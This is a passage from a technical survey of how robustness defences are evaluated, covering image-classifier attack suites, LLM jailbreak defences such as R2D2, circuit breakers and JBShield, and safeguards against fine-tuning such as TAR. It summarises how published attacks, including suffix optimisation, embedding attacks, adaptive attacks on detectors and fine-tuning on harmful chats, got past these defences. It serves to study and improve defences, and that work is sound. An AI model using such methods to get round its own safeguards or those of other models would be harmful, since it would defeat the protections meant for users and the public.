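Robustness to one attack type carried over to others only weakly and unevenly. L∞ training raised ResNet-50's accuracy from zero to 38.9% against the L∞ attack, but only from 1.6% to 10.0% on the unseen types. The larger ConvNeXt model had no L∞ robustness but still did better on UA2 than either adversarially trained ResNet-50. The 27.7% scored by DINOv2, the best model in the study, came from large-scale pretraining, not adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, adding PixMix, a data-augmentation method, to L∞ training raised UA2 from 37.3% to 45.1% and also raised accuracy on ordinary images.

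The choice of test attacks can determine which defence scores higher. Kaufmann and colleagues recommend L2 training as a stronger baseline than L∞ training, but for this pair of ResNet-50 models its advantage comes entirely from the JPEG attack, where L2 training kept 39.7% accuracy and L∞ training 6.9%. Average accuracy over the other seven attacks was almost the same, at 10.2% for L2 and 10.4% for L∞.

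Averaging also hides the worst case. The L2 model has a UA2 of 13.9%, but an attacker who can choose among the eight attack types can cut its accuracy to 0.3% or less with the coloured polygons. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, lists "average robustness approximates worst-case safety" as one of the field's untested assumptions. It cites work by Dai and colleagues in which worst-case robustness fell below random guessing even as averages improved. UA2 is useful for measuring how well a defence generalises, but a claim about robustness should also give the lowest accuracy.

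### Can a fixed suite stay reliable?

The main argument for a fixed suite is that it makes results comparable, because every defence faces the same attacks. It also requires only modest computation. Croce and Hein estimated that AutoAttack used about as much as the original evaluations had on average. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as RobustBench's standard tool.

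A suite is also harder to run badly than a hand-tuned attack, but researchers can still weaken it by changing its defaults. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) dropped FAB and cut the steps from 100 to 40 to save computation, which raised the scores by about half a point over the public leaderboard. The paper discloses these changes and applies them to its baseline models too, so its own comparisons are probably fair. But half a point is not negligible on a leaderboard where gaps of 0.7 and 1.3 points separated the top three CIFAR-10 models in 2021.

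Using one attack from a standard suite is riskier than running the whole suite. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) tested several gradient attacks with cross-entropy loss, including APGD, on classifiers that read marks on ballots. All the many-step attacks encountered gradient masking on one of the networks. One attack left accuracy at 16% even with effectively no limit on the size of the change, when it should have fallen to zero. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), which introduces a benchmark for attacks, also warns against trusting off-the-shelf implementations without checking them.

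The usual objection to a public attack suite is that developers will tune their defences to it, perhaps without meaning to. If a team tries twenty variants and publishes the one with the highest AutoAttack score, it will tend to choose one whose robustness AutoAttack overestimates. *Auto-ART* ranks the assumption that "a fixed attack suite represents safety" as the most consequential of the eight it examines, because new attacks routinely expose weaknesses missed by suites that had seemed sufficient. Croce and colleagues invited outside attacks on RobustBench models partly to prevent such tuning.

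The leaderboard contains a clear example of a misleading score. *MeanSparse* (2024) adds an operation to a trained classifier to make its internal features sparser. On RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list, this raised AutoAttack accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%, which would have put the model first. A version of APGD that used BPDA to get around the added operation reduced accuracy to 73.10%, below the original model's 73.71%. On the CIFAR-100 list, the same approach reduced accuracy from 44.78% to 42.25%, below the original model's 42.67%. The developers had also tested the model with ordinary PGD, and the addition appeared to help there too. This was weak evidence because PGD and APGD follow the same gradients and can fail for the same reason. These results don't show that the developers tuned their method to AutoAttack, but anyone choosing a defence by its AutoAttack score would have chosen wrongly.

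For ordinary adversarial training, however, AutoAttack seems close to the best available attack, and this is where researchers have tested it most. On the same lists, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model with 73.71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack has the same accuracy under the best known attack. A newer attack called MALT changed the leading CIFAR-100 model's robust accuracy by only 0.01 points. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) derived another attack from a different objective, and that attack's estimates on CIFAR-10 matched AutoAttack's. AutoAttack is much less dependable for a defence that adds an unfamiliar component, and small improvements from such a component should be treated as unproven until someone attacks it directly.

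A fixed suite is also a poor way to rank undefended models. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) used weaker attacks to compare ordinary classifiers because AutoAttack left nearly all of them with under 10% accuracy.

Automation may eventually make purpose-built attacks easier to develop. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether AI models can break published defences on their own. The model can get the defence's source code, a working implementation and 1,000 images, and must return altered images that stay within the permitted change. In early experiments, giving the model the paper describing the defence as well did not help and sometimes made the attacks worse. If AI models become good at this task, adaptive tests could become nearly as routine as running AutoAttack, and developers would have less reason to rely on a fixed suite alone.

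## Jailbreak defences tested on unseen attacks: R2D2 and circuit breakers

Jailbreak test results from different papers were hard to compare in 2023, as image classifier results had been before AutoAttack. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) counted at least nine ways of running jailbreak tests. In some of them, changing how much text the model could write changed the attack success rate (ASR) by up to 30%. ASR here is the share of attack prompts that draw out the forbidden behaviour.

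The HarmBench benchmark gave researchers a common test, and *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) still describes it as standardised. Two defences tested on it, R2D2 and circuit breakers, did very well against some attacks and failed against others.

### How HarmBench works

HarmBench lists 510 behaviours that a public model should not show, such as writing malware or defaming somebody. Of these, 400 use text alone and 110 also use an image. For 100 of the text behaviours, the request comes with background material, such as a profile of the intended victim. One of the researchers searched Google for answers to a sample of requests. The searches found answers to about half of the requests from two older datasets, but to none of the HarmBench requests with background material.

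In a HarmBench test, an attack method writes prompts for each behaviour, the model replies to each prompt with up to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a classifier judges whether the reply carries out the behaviour. Clear but flawed attempts, such as malware with bugs, count as successes, so that a model does not look safe merely because it is incompetent. The classifier is a fine-tuned language model that agreed with human judges 93.2% of the time. For copyrighted text, HarmBench instead checks whether the reply matches the original.

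The first release compared 18 attack methods on 33 models. The ones that matter most here are:

- **GCG** (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) uses the model's gradients to choose a string of tokens to add after the request.
- **PAIR** has a second language model write a prompt, read the reply and try again. **TAP** does the same along several branches, and **TAP-T** reuses prompts that TAP developed against a different model.
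- **AutoDAN** starts from handwritten jailbreaks and evolves them with a genetic algorithm.
- **Direct request** simply asks for the behaviour.

Mazeika and colleagues set aside 100 behaviours for development and 410 for the final test, and forbid tuning on the test behaviours. They also supply a separate classifier for development, because several earlier attacks had used the same judge to guide the search and to score the result. On the human-labelled replies, the development classifier made 51 errors and the test classifier made 41, with only 26 in common. A method that learns to exploit one classifier will therefore not necessarily succeed against the other.

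These rules hold out requests and the judge, but not attacks. All 18 methods are public and a developer may train against any of them, so an attack is unseen only if the developer chose not to train against it. Mazeika and colleagues also concentrated on defences built into the model. They accepted that a filter around a model needs an attack designed for it, but thought an existing set of attacks could more easily establish the robustness of a defence inside the model. R2D2 and circuit breakers are both built into the model.

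### R2D2: training against one optimiser

R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), which Mazeika and colleagues introduced with the benchmark, is a form of adversarial training with GCG as the attacker. GCG took about 20 minutes to produce one attack prompt for a seven-billion-parameter model, so generating prompts from scratch for every batch was impractical. The researchers instead maintained a pool of 180 attack prompts and kept improving them as the model changed. In each of 500 rounds, they picked eight prompts from the pool, ran five steps of GCG on them against the current model, and updated the model's weights. Every 50 rounds, they reset a fifth of the pool to keep the prompts varied.

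GCG searches for a prompt *x* that makes the model likely to begin with a compliant phrase *t*. R2D2 trains the model to avoid *t* and to give a fixed refusal *r* instead, using two losses:

$$L_{\text{away}} = -\log\big(1 - p_\theta(t \mid x)\big), \qquad L_{\text{toward}} = -\log p_\theta(r \mid x)$$

Here *p*<sub>θ</sub> is the probability that the model, with weights θ, gives to a reply. The first loss is about 2.3 when the compliant phrase has a probability of 0.9, and about 0.1 when that probability is 0.1. A third loss, on ordinary conversations, preserves the model's general ability.

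The table compares R2D2 with Zephyr 7B, a similar model that was not trained to avoid harmful answers. The figures are ASRs in percent over the text behaviours.

| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| GCG (used in R2D2's training) | 69.5 | 5.5 |
| AutoPrompt (another suffix optimiser) | 60.5 | 5.5 |
| PEZ (another suffix optimiser) | 62.5 | 2.9 |
| AutoDAN | 75.0 | 17.0 |
| PAIR | 58.8 | 48.0 |
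| TAP | 66.5 | 60.8 |

R2D2's training did not use AutoPrompt or PEZ, but both belong to the same attack family as GCG because they also build a suffix token by token. A test limited to these two attacks would have made R2D2 appear to generalise well. Against TAP, whose prompts read like ordinary prose, the training lowered the ASR by less than six points.

R2D2 had the third-lowest average attack success rate (ASR) of all the models, but seven of the sixteen text attacks in that average optimise a suffix. R2D2's ASR averages 2.7% over those seven and 31.4% over the other nine.

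The results also suggest that GCG was a poor test of R2D2. Asking the model directly for the behaviour worked 14.2% of the time, more often than GCG did. For requests with background material, asking directly worked 48% of the time and GCG 21%. An attacker can always leave the suffix off, so a competent attack should never do worse than no attack. R2D2 had probably learned, in part, to refuse any request followed by a GCG-like suffix. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that developers may need to train against several kinds of attack.

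### Circuit breakers: training on harmful output

Several of the same researchers soon tried to avoid training against attacks. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) reasoned that attackers can word a request in endless ways, but the model must represent the harmful content internally to write it. If training disrupts that representation, the defence should work whichever prompt led to it, so they called the method "attack-agnostic". They also argued that a language model writes its answer in many steps, and each step is another chance to interrupt the answer.

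The training uses two copies of a model. One stays frozen, and the other learns through a small set of added weights. Both process the same text, and the training compares their activations at the 10th and 20th layers. Some of the text is harmful material the researchers generated with an uncensored model. The rest is ordinary conversation and examples of proper refusals, which the model should continue to handle as before. If a model already refuses well, a harmful request will not put it into the state that the training is meant to disrupt, so the researchers trained it on the harmful answers without the requests.

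Let *h* be the frozen copy's activations and *h′* the trained copy's. The two losses are

$$L_{\text{reroute}} = \max\big(0, \cos(h, h')\big), \qquad L_{\text{retain}} = \lVert h - h' \rVert$$

The rerouting loss applies to harmful text and the retaining loss to everything else. Suppose that *h* is (3, 4). If *h′* is also (3, 4), the cosine is 1 and the rerouting loss is at its maximum. If training moves *h′* to (4, −3), the two are at right angles and the loss is 0. Turning *h′* further away does not reduce the loss any more. The weight on rerouting starts high and falls during training, while the weight on retaining ordinary behaviour rises. Training took 150 steps and 20 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with 16 hours on eight for R2D2.

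Zou and colleagues tested the method on two models, using some of HarmBench's strongest attacks and several others. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's own answer. In an embedding attack, which requires the model's weights, the attacker directly adjusts the numbers that the model converts words into. The table gives ASRs in percent, and the averages cover all ten tests in the original paper.

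| Attack | Mistral 7B | R2D2 | Mistral 7B with circuit breakers | Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 16.5 | 4.9 | 1.2 |
| GCG | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 | 2.5 |
| PAIR | 69.5 | 59.9 | 23.3 | 7.5 |
| TAP-T | 85.8 | 68.7 | 17.5 | 2.1 |
| Prefilling | 95.0 | 46.9 | 4.9 | 3.3 |
| Embedding | 92.1 | 46.3 | 15.7 | 9.6 |
| Average of ten | 76.7 | 31.7 | 9.8 | 3.8 |

Circuit breakers made the models only slightly less useful. Mistral's score on a test of conversational ability fell from 7.60 to 7.53, and the share of harmless requests it refused rose from 2.0% to 3.4%. R2D2 refused 10.6% of the same requests. Llama 3's refusals rose more than Mistral's, from 2.2% to 6.2%.

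The attacks were not completely unseen, because the researchers chose the training settings using fixed attack prompts from HarmBench's validation set. None of the attacks was adaptive, which is a more serious limitation. GCG and the embedding attack optimised against the defended model, but with their usual objectives and settings.

The argument for generalisation is also incomplete. Training on outputs means the developer does not have to anticipate every prompt, but the training data must cover every kind of harmful output. When Zou and colleagues trained separate models on single categories of harm, each model's robustness in other categories depended largely on how similar they were to the one it was trained on. The method also moves the activations for harmful text away from where they used to be, but a different pattern of activations might still lead to the same text.

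### How later attacks reached 100%

Within about a month, Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, questioned the embedding results. An embedding attack has no limit on how much it may change the input. Like an attack that may replace a whole picture, it should succeed nearly every time, so ASRs of 15.7% and 9.6% suggested a faulty attack. They made three changes:

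1. They replaced the optimiser, because the original was very sensitive to its step size.
2. They started the search from a meaningful instruction instead of a row of identical filler tokens.
3. They collected 20 replies per request during the search, and counted the request as broken if any reply was harmful.

The first two changes raised the ASR to 57.2% on Mistral and 51.7% on Llama 3 without extra computation. The third raised it to 100% on both, partly because the attacker now had 20 chances per request. This is a fair measure of what an attacker can achieve, but it is not directly comparable with the original figures. Schwinn and Geisler tuned nothing further, and a manual check of the automated judge suggested that it had not inflated the result.

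The same attack also reached 100% on three models without circuit breakers. So the result refutes the claim of robustness to embedding attacks, but it cannot show whether circuit breakers make other attacks harder. Both teams accept that embedding attacks are unrealistic against a model with private weights, so the result matters mainly for models with public weights and as a check on how well the original researchers ran their attack.

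Nasr and colleagues overcame this limitation in October 2025 with an attack that works entirely through text. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model to propose attack prompts, scoring each prompt and updating the model's weights to improve later ones. The attack reached 100% ASR against circuit breakers on HarmBench, and the researchers checked the successful attacks by hand. They group circuit breakers with defences that train on known attacks, a label that fits poorly because circuit breakers train on harmful text, but this does not affect the result. The attack's success counts against Mazeika and colleagues' view that an existing set of attacks is enough to test a defence inside the model.

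The first low scores were still informative. On Mistral, circuit breakers beat R2D2 in eight of the ten tests, all except GCG and requests translated into other languages. Disrupting harmful output therefore generalised to existing attacks better than training against GCG did. It also took less computation and led to fewer refusals of harmless requests. Someone running public attack tools at the original paper's settings would have failed on most requests.

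The original scores could not support the paper's claim that the method is "highly robust against adversarial attacks". PAIR succeeded 23.3% of the time on Mistral and the embedding attack 9.6% of the time on Llama 3, so robustness was at most about 77% and 90% respectively. Schwinn and Geisler's attack lowered both upper bounds to zero for an attacker who has the weights.

### JBShield and a repair tested by its own designers

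JBShield, a later defence, also reads a model's internal activations, but uses them to detect attacks. It scores how toxic a prompt appears and how much it resembles a jailbreak, and flags the prompt only if both scores are high. A second component then shifts the activations to steer the model towards a safe answer. JBShield's developers tested it against variants of GCG modified to manipulate the two scores, and reported an ASR of 0% on Llama 3 8B. In *Revisiting JBShield* (May 2026), Derya and Sunar noted that the original paper gave few details of this attack and that they could find no public code for it.

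They built their own attack in stages, with full access to the model and the defence and up to 600 search steps for each of 100 HarmBench requests. An attack that only weakened the model's tendency to refuse succeeded at most 6.1% of the time, because the detector caught nearly everything. One that only lowered the detector's toxicity score reached 50%. An attack that did both reached 53.4% against the detector and 30.7% against the component that steers the model. The jailbreak score stayed high throughout, but JBShield flags a prompt only when both scores are high, so the attacker had to lower only one.

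These percentages leave out requests for which the search produced no suffix. The 53.4% is a share of 88 suffixes and the 50% a share of 94, so each attack succeeded on 47 of the 100 requests. The combined attack was no more successful overall, although Derya and Sunar present it as the strongest. Either figure refutes the original 0%. When they recalibrated JBShield with different amounts of data, the combined attack still had ASRs between 43.6% and 64.1% against the detector.

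Their proposed repair, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), does not depend on two separate alarms. It measures how closely the model's activations align with a direction associated with refusal, at three layers and for the last five tokens. This gives a list **f** of 15 numbers for each prompt. RTV compares the list with those of ordinary harmless prompts and ordinary harmful ones, and flags any prompt that is far from both:

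$$M = \min(d_{\text{harmless}}, d_{\text{harmful}}), \qquad d_c = \sqrt{(\mathbf{f} - \mu_c)^{\top}\, \Sigma_c^{-1}\, (\mathbf{f} - \mu_c)}$$

Here μ<sub>c</sub> is the average list for group *c*, and Σ<sub>c</sub> describes how the numbers in that group vary together. If each list held only one number, *d* would be that number's distance from the average in standard deviations. An ordinary harmful request passes the check, so the model has to refuse it based on its own training. Calibrating RTV requires no jailbreak examples.

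With a threshold set to flag about 5% of ordinary prompts, RTV caught all 164 prompts from the attack that had beaten JBShield. At 1%, it caught 133. Those prompts had not been adapted to RTV, so Derya and Sunar wrote two new attacks that used full knowledge of its measurements and threshold. The better one succeeded on 7% of requests and took, on average, 13 times as many search steps as the earlier attack on JBShield. They attribute the low success rate to a conflict between the attacker's goals, because weakening refusal pushes the 15 numbers away from the values typical of harmless prompts.

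This is much better evidence than JBShield's original 0%, but the same people designed the repair and the attacks on it, and they tested only one model. Most runs used all 600 steps, so allowing more might raise the 7%. Derya and Sunar suspect it would not, because the successful runs usually finished early, on requests that were already close to harmless ones. Both attacks were also designed only to make prompts resemble harmless ones, although RTV also accepts prompts that resemble ordinary harmful ones.

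Existing attacks from another family may be a bigger problem. RTV caught only 58% of PAIR prompts and 72% of AutoDAN prompts, while JBShield caught 77% and 97%. JBShield had an advantage because it was given examples of each type of attack. Still, 21 of the 50 PAIR prompts got past RTV without any adaptation. A prompt that gets past the detector won't necessarily produce a harmful answer, but an adaptive attack that started from PAIR would probably do better than one that started from GCG.

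## TAR: a safeguard trained against six fine-tuning attackers and tested against 26

An attacker who can download a model does not need a clever prompt, because he can fine-tune the model (train it further on data of his choice), which quickly removes most safeguards. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers on a fixed set of HarmBench prompts. The attack success rate was 1.4% before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on 541 chats in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, it averaged 84.8% over five versions of the attack.

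The same paper introduces TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), a form of adversarial training in which the simulated attacker changes the model's weights instead of its input. Its biosecurity experiment is unusually useful for studying held-out attacks because the paper lists the data, optimiser and budget of every training and test attacker. Tamirisa and colleagues released the paper in August 2024 and revised it until February 2025, changing both the test attackers and the main results.

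### What the WMDP benchmark measures

TAR's biosecurity version is meant to stop a model from supplying expert knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon. A direct test would need a list of dangerous questions and answers, which nobody could safely publish. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduces a substitute, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). The published version has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%.

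Experts wrote questions about precursors to hazardous knowledge, closely related topics and parts of the hazardous knowledge itself. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. For biology and chemistry, two more judged whether it was too sensitive to release. The team moved 122 sensitive biology questions to a private set, to check whether a model that had lost the public knowledge had also lost the more dangerous kind. They report that models with lower WMDP scores were less able to help with misuse.

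Li and colleagues think a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. A high-scoring model is not necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. But a low score is harder to interpret if developers trained the model to score low, because the model may still have the knowledge even if the questions don't elicit it.

Li and colleagues looked for such hidden knowledge in models treated with their own unlearning method, RMU, which disrupts a model's activations on hazardous text. They trained simple classifiers to read the answers from the activations, but the classifiers scored only slightly better than chance. They also ran GCG for 2,500 steps on one biology and one cybersecurity question, and the model produced gibberish. Both results suggested that the knowledge was gone. However, in an earlier version of the TAR paper,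 RMU cut Llama 3's biosecurity score to 31.2%, and fine-tuning attacks then raised it to an average of 57.7%. The attacks may have uncovered old knowledge or helped the model relearn it quickly. Either would help an attacker, and a WMDP score cannot show which happened.

Researchers still use the benchmark to compare unlearning methods, for example in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026).

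### How TAR trains against fine-tuning

TAR starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. Tamirisa and colleagues used one that pushes the model's activations on restricted text towards fixed random values. On its own, this brought the biosecurity score close to chance, but fine-tuning raised it to an average of 59.4% in the earlier version's tests. The training that makes the safeguard harder to remove then repeats these steps:

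1. The software picks one of the training attackers and fine-tunes the current model for 64 steps, as that attacker would. This is the inner loop.
2. At regular points along the way, it tests the attacked model on restricted text that the simulated attacker has not used, and computes a loss that is low if the model still fails on this text.
3. It works out how to change the attacked model's weights to reduce that loss, and applies the change to the weights from before the attack. This is the outer loop.
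4. In the same update, it adjusts the weights to preserve performance on harmless text. It then discards the attacked copy and starts again.

Tamirisa and colleagues ran the outer loop 750 times for each kind of restricted knowledge, on eight graphics processors. The objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}\sim A_{\text{train}}}\Big[L_{\text{TR}}\big(\text{attack}(\theta);\, D_{\text{TR}}\big)\Big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, L_{\text{retain}}\big(\theta;\, D_{\text{retain}}\big)$$

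Here θ is the model's weights before an attack, attack(θ) is the weights after it, and *A*<sub>train</sub> is the set of training attackers. *D*<sub>TR</sub> is the restricted text withheld from the simulated attacker, and *L*<sub>TR</sub> is the loss on it. *D*<sub>retain</sub> is the harmless text. The constants λ<sub>TR</sub> and λ<sub>retain</sub>, which were 4 and 1, set the balance between resisting attacks and keeping the model useful.

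The retain loss has two parts:

$$L_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{retain}}}\Big[L_{\text{LM}}(\theta, x) + \lVert h_{\theta}(x) - h_{\theta_0}(x)\rVert^2\Big]$$

*L*<sub>LM</sub> is the model's ordinary error in predicting the next word. The other part compares the model's activations *h* on a harmless text *x* with those of a frozen copy, θ<sub>0</sub>, made before the outer loop began. Circuit breakers use a similar term.

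Step 3 approximates the gradient, because computing it exactly would mean tracing how each weight affects all 64 steps of fine-tuning, which is impractical for a model with billions of weights. TAR treats the attack as a fixed amount added to the weights, so that a small change to the weights before the attack produces the same change afterwards. BPDA makes the same kind of approximation when it treats a rounding step as if it returned its input unchanged. TAR also saves computation by reusing each attack. A 64-step attack passes through the results of many shorter ones, and TAR can measure the loss at each of those points.

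The choice of *L*<sub>TR</sub> made a large difference. Tamirisa and colleagues tried maximising the attacker's own loss, which measures how badly the attacked model predicts restricted text. The model learned to make this loss jump at the start of the attack, but the attacker recovered within a few steps. They had more success maximising the entropy of the attacked model's predictions, a measure of how uncertain they are. Entropy is about 1.39 if a model gives four possible words a 25% chance each, and about 0.17 if it gives one word 97% and the others 1% each. By the end of training, entropy stayed high throughout the simulated attack. Mazeika (2024), one of the paper's senior authors, said in a talk on it with the same title that it was "crazy and surprising" that the method worked on large language models at all.

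### The attackers in training and testing

The table compares the biosecurity attackers used to train TAR with those used to test it in the revised paper. The learning rate is the size of each optimiser step, and the batch size is the number of text samples used per step. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added weights.

| | Training | Testing |
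|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 6 | 26 |
| Steps | 64 | 500 by default |
| Optimiser | AdamW | AdamW, a schedule-free version of it, Adadelta, and gradient descent with momentum |
| Learning rate | Two values | The same two and others |
| Schedule for the learning rate | No warm-up | Also a gradual warm-up, or periodic restarts |
| Batch size | 64 | 32, 64 or 128 |
| Weights trained | All | All, or a small added set |
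| Data | Two biology collections, or harmless text followed by biology | One of the training collections, harmless text, both in sequence, or an unseen collection |

A typical test attacker takes almost eight times as many steps as a training attacker. The data varies much less. Twenty of the 26 test attackers fine-tune on a biology collection that the training attackers also used, and only two use the unseen collection.

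Those two attackers are probably the most relevant to the benchmark. The unseen collection consists of papers that Li and colleagues gathered for unlearning, including those from which experts wrote the WMDP biology questions. An attacker who fine-tunes on it is therefore training the model on the source material for those questions. The earlier version of the paper reported that TAR withstood even 5,000 steps on this collection.

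TAR's developers also split each training collection at random, using 80% for the simulated attackers and 20% to compute the loss. This helps the training work, but a random split does not make later attacks that use the same collection held out in any useful sense.

### What TAR achieved and what it cost

The table gives accuracy in percent for Llama 3 8B. The WMDP columns measure restricted knowledge, so lower is better. The general knowledge columns use MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, excluding those related to the restricted subject.

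| Domain | WMDP, undefended | WMDP, TAR before attack | WMDP, TAR after attack (average) | General knowledge, undefended | General knowledge, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

For biosecurity, this is a large improvement over earlier safeguards. If a model knows some of the answers and guesses the rest, a score of 70.5% means it knows about 61% of them, and a score of 35.2% means it knows about 14%. In the earlier version's tests, which used 28 attackers, four other methods averaged between 57.2% and 60.1%.

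The results for chemistry and cybersecurity look even better but are weaker evidence. The undefended model had less knowledge of those subjects for an attacker to recover. Tamirisa and colleagues also could not find an unseen dataset of comparable quality for either subject, so all 24 attackers in each reused familiar data. These attacks varied the optimiser and other settings, but they cannot show whether the safeguard would survive fine-tuning on new chemistry or cybersecurity text.

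TAR lowered the model's general knowledge score by 12.6 points in the biosecurity version, a substantial loss for a general-purpose model. Developers can reduce this loss by lowering λ<sub>TR</sub>, but doing so weakens the safeguard. In the earlier version, reducing λ<sub>TR</sub> from 4 to 1 raised the general knowledge score from 54.9% to 62.5%, but it also raised biosecurity accuracy after attack from 31.3% to 40.8%.

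A comparison with SOPHON, a method other researchers designed for image models, shows why this kind of test needs a utility constraint. Tamirisa and colleagues adapted SOPHON to language models, and it kept biosecurity accuracy after attack to 28.3%, a better result than TAR's. But it protected the restricted knowledge by destroying the model's general abilities, leaving a general knowledge score of 27.2%, barely above guessing.

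A model protected by TAR could still learn a harmless subject. In the earlier version, Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned the biosecurity model on economics texts for 800 steps. Its accuracy on economics questions rose from 56.7% to 64.2%, while its biosecurity score stayed at 24.0%. This matters because people often download open models to fine-tune them for harmless purposes. But the test covered only one subject and one learning rate, so it does not show that every such use would work.

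### The weak spots behind the average

An average over 26 attackers, like UA2 for image classifiers, can hide the worst case. For example, if 21 attackers left the biosecurity score at its original 28.1% and the other five raised it to 65%, the average would be about 35.2%.

TAR failed against parameter-efficient fine-tuning and against some learning rates that were absent from its training. Both are ordinary fine-tuning choices. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning needs less memory than training all the weights, so an attacker with modest equipment might well try it first. The learning rate is among the first settings people adjust when fine-tuning does not work.

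These failures suggest that TAR partly learned to resist a particular way of optimising. Its success against other optimisers, at up to eight times the training budget, shows that its resistance extended beyond the exact attacks used in training. But something like gradient masking may explain part of that success. In the earlier version, the attacker's loss against TAR fell at first, then levelled off after about 200 steps and stayed high until the attack ended at 1,000. In another test, the flat stretch usually lasted longer if TAR had trained against longer simulated attacks. A flat loss may mean that the knowledge is hard to recover, or only that AdamW cannot recover it at that learning rate.

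The refusal version of TAR did much worse. It was meant to keep a model refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning, and all five test attackers used the unseen set of 541 chats. The average ASR after these attacks was 63.9%, compared with 72.5% for ordinary Llama 3. Before any fine-tuning attack, the TAR model was easier to jailbreak than ordinary Llama 3, with an ASR of 31.4% compared with 14.7%, and it scored 6.3 instead of 8.1 on a test of conversational ability. This experiment used a different loss and only 100 rounds of the outer loop, so the unseen data may not explain the poor result. The result is still a reason not to extend the biosecurity finding to other safeguards.

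### How much was really held out?

Developers may know a test attacker even if they didn't train their defence against it. Tamirisa and colleagues settled on many of their test attackers during early experiments, and added others after finding attacks that broke intermediate versions of TAR. They then kept improving the method and reported its results against the full set. Many of the 26 were therefore development attackers, meaning attacks that a defence's developers see and use while improving it.

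One of these test attackers fine-tunes in two stages, first on harmless text and then on restricted text. It had broken versions of TAR trained only against attacks that used restricted text. The developers then added a 64-step version of it to the simulated attackers used in training. Biosecurity accuracy after the full two-stage attack fell from 58.7% to 29.7%, and the average over all 26 attackers fell from 44.9% to 35.2%.

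This repair did more than block one known attack. Only two of the 26 attackers are two-stage. Even if the success rates of both fell by the full 29 points, they would account for only 2.2 points of the 9.7-point fall in the average. The other 24 must have become less successful too, by about eight points on average. Training on a more varied set of attackers therefore seems to help against attackers outside that set, as Mazeika and colleagues had suggested for jailbreaks.

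But the repair also changed what the two-stage result measures. The 58.7% came from an attack that TAR's training had not covered, whereas by the time of the 29.7% result, TAR had been trained on a shorter version of the attack. The 58.7% is therefore a better guide to what the next unfamiliar attack might do. It may be too pessimistic, since the developers noticed this attack because it worked, but the 35.2% average is probably too optimistic.

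Tamirisa and colleagues suggest that future work could "easily" fix the weakness to parameter-efficient fine-tuning in the same way. Perhaps it could, but this would mean training against another of the test attackers, so the developers would need a new one to find out whether the repaired safeguard generalises.

TAR's own settings may also depend on the test. In the earlier version, Tamirisa and colleagues justify using 64 inner steps partly by the robustness this gives against the attackers in their evaluation. Choosing a setting this way is fine during development, but it makes those attackers less reliable as a final test, just as AutoAttack is less reliable for testing a defence tuned to it.

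Training and test attacks can also overlap by accident. Each fine-tuning step starts from the weights that the last one produced, so the same text in a different order makes a different attack. The revised paper discloses that in the first release, the test orders were a subset of the training orders. The test attacks had new optimisers and longer budgets, but they presented the text in a sequence that the model had already been trained to resist. A list of optimisers and datasets would not have revealed this overlap.

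The average biosecurity accuracy after attack was 31.3% in the earlier version and 35.2% in the revised one. The default attack also became shorter, from 1,000 steps to 500, which should have lowered this accuracy and made the safeguard look stronger. The change in data order may explain the increase, but the set of attackers and the model's score before attack also changed, so the figures do not isolate its effect.

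Most of the test attackers also changed only one or two settings at a time. In the earlier version's list, for example, every attacker that used the unseen collection also used AdamW and trained all the weights. None combined the unseen collection with parameter-efficient fine-tuning, although an attacker who has the weights could. The 26 attackers are therefore less varied than you might expect from their number, and many differ from each other mainly in learning rate.

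Tamirisa and colleagues claim only that their suite "allows measuring incremental progress", using the number and strength of known attacks that a safeguard withstands. They accept that attackers can eventually get around tamper resistance, and that developers cannot recall released weights. The suite is a sensible way to compare successive versions of a safeguard. Simple fine-tuning is cheap and widely available, so a safeguard that stops most of it is better than one that stops almost none.

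The number of attacks withstood is a poor measure of robustness, though, because a developer can raise it by adding near-copies of an attack that already fails. The count also gives no extra weight to the attack that a real attacker would choose. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), who later tested TAR, warn in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that such evaluations can easily make safeguards look more durable than they are.

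## Independent re-tests of fine-tuning safeguards

TAR's developers chose the attacks on their safeguard, wrote the software that ran them and decided how to score the results. Independent testers can vary all three. Qi and colleagues did this for TAR and an earlier safeguard, RepNoise. They kept to the threat models in the original papers, and both safeguards failed under small changes to the tests. A larger study, TamperBench, later used an automated search to choose the attack settings.

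### RepNoise

RepNoise (Representation Noising), which Rosati and colleagues published in 2024, is meant to keep a model refusing harmful questions after an attacker has fine-tuned it. Its training minimises

$$L = L_{\text{retain}} - \alpha\, L_{\text{harmful}} + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(z \mid x)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big)$$

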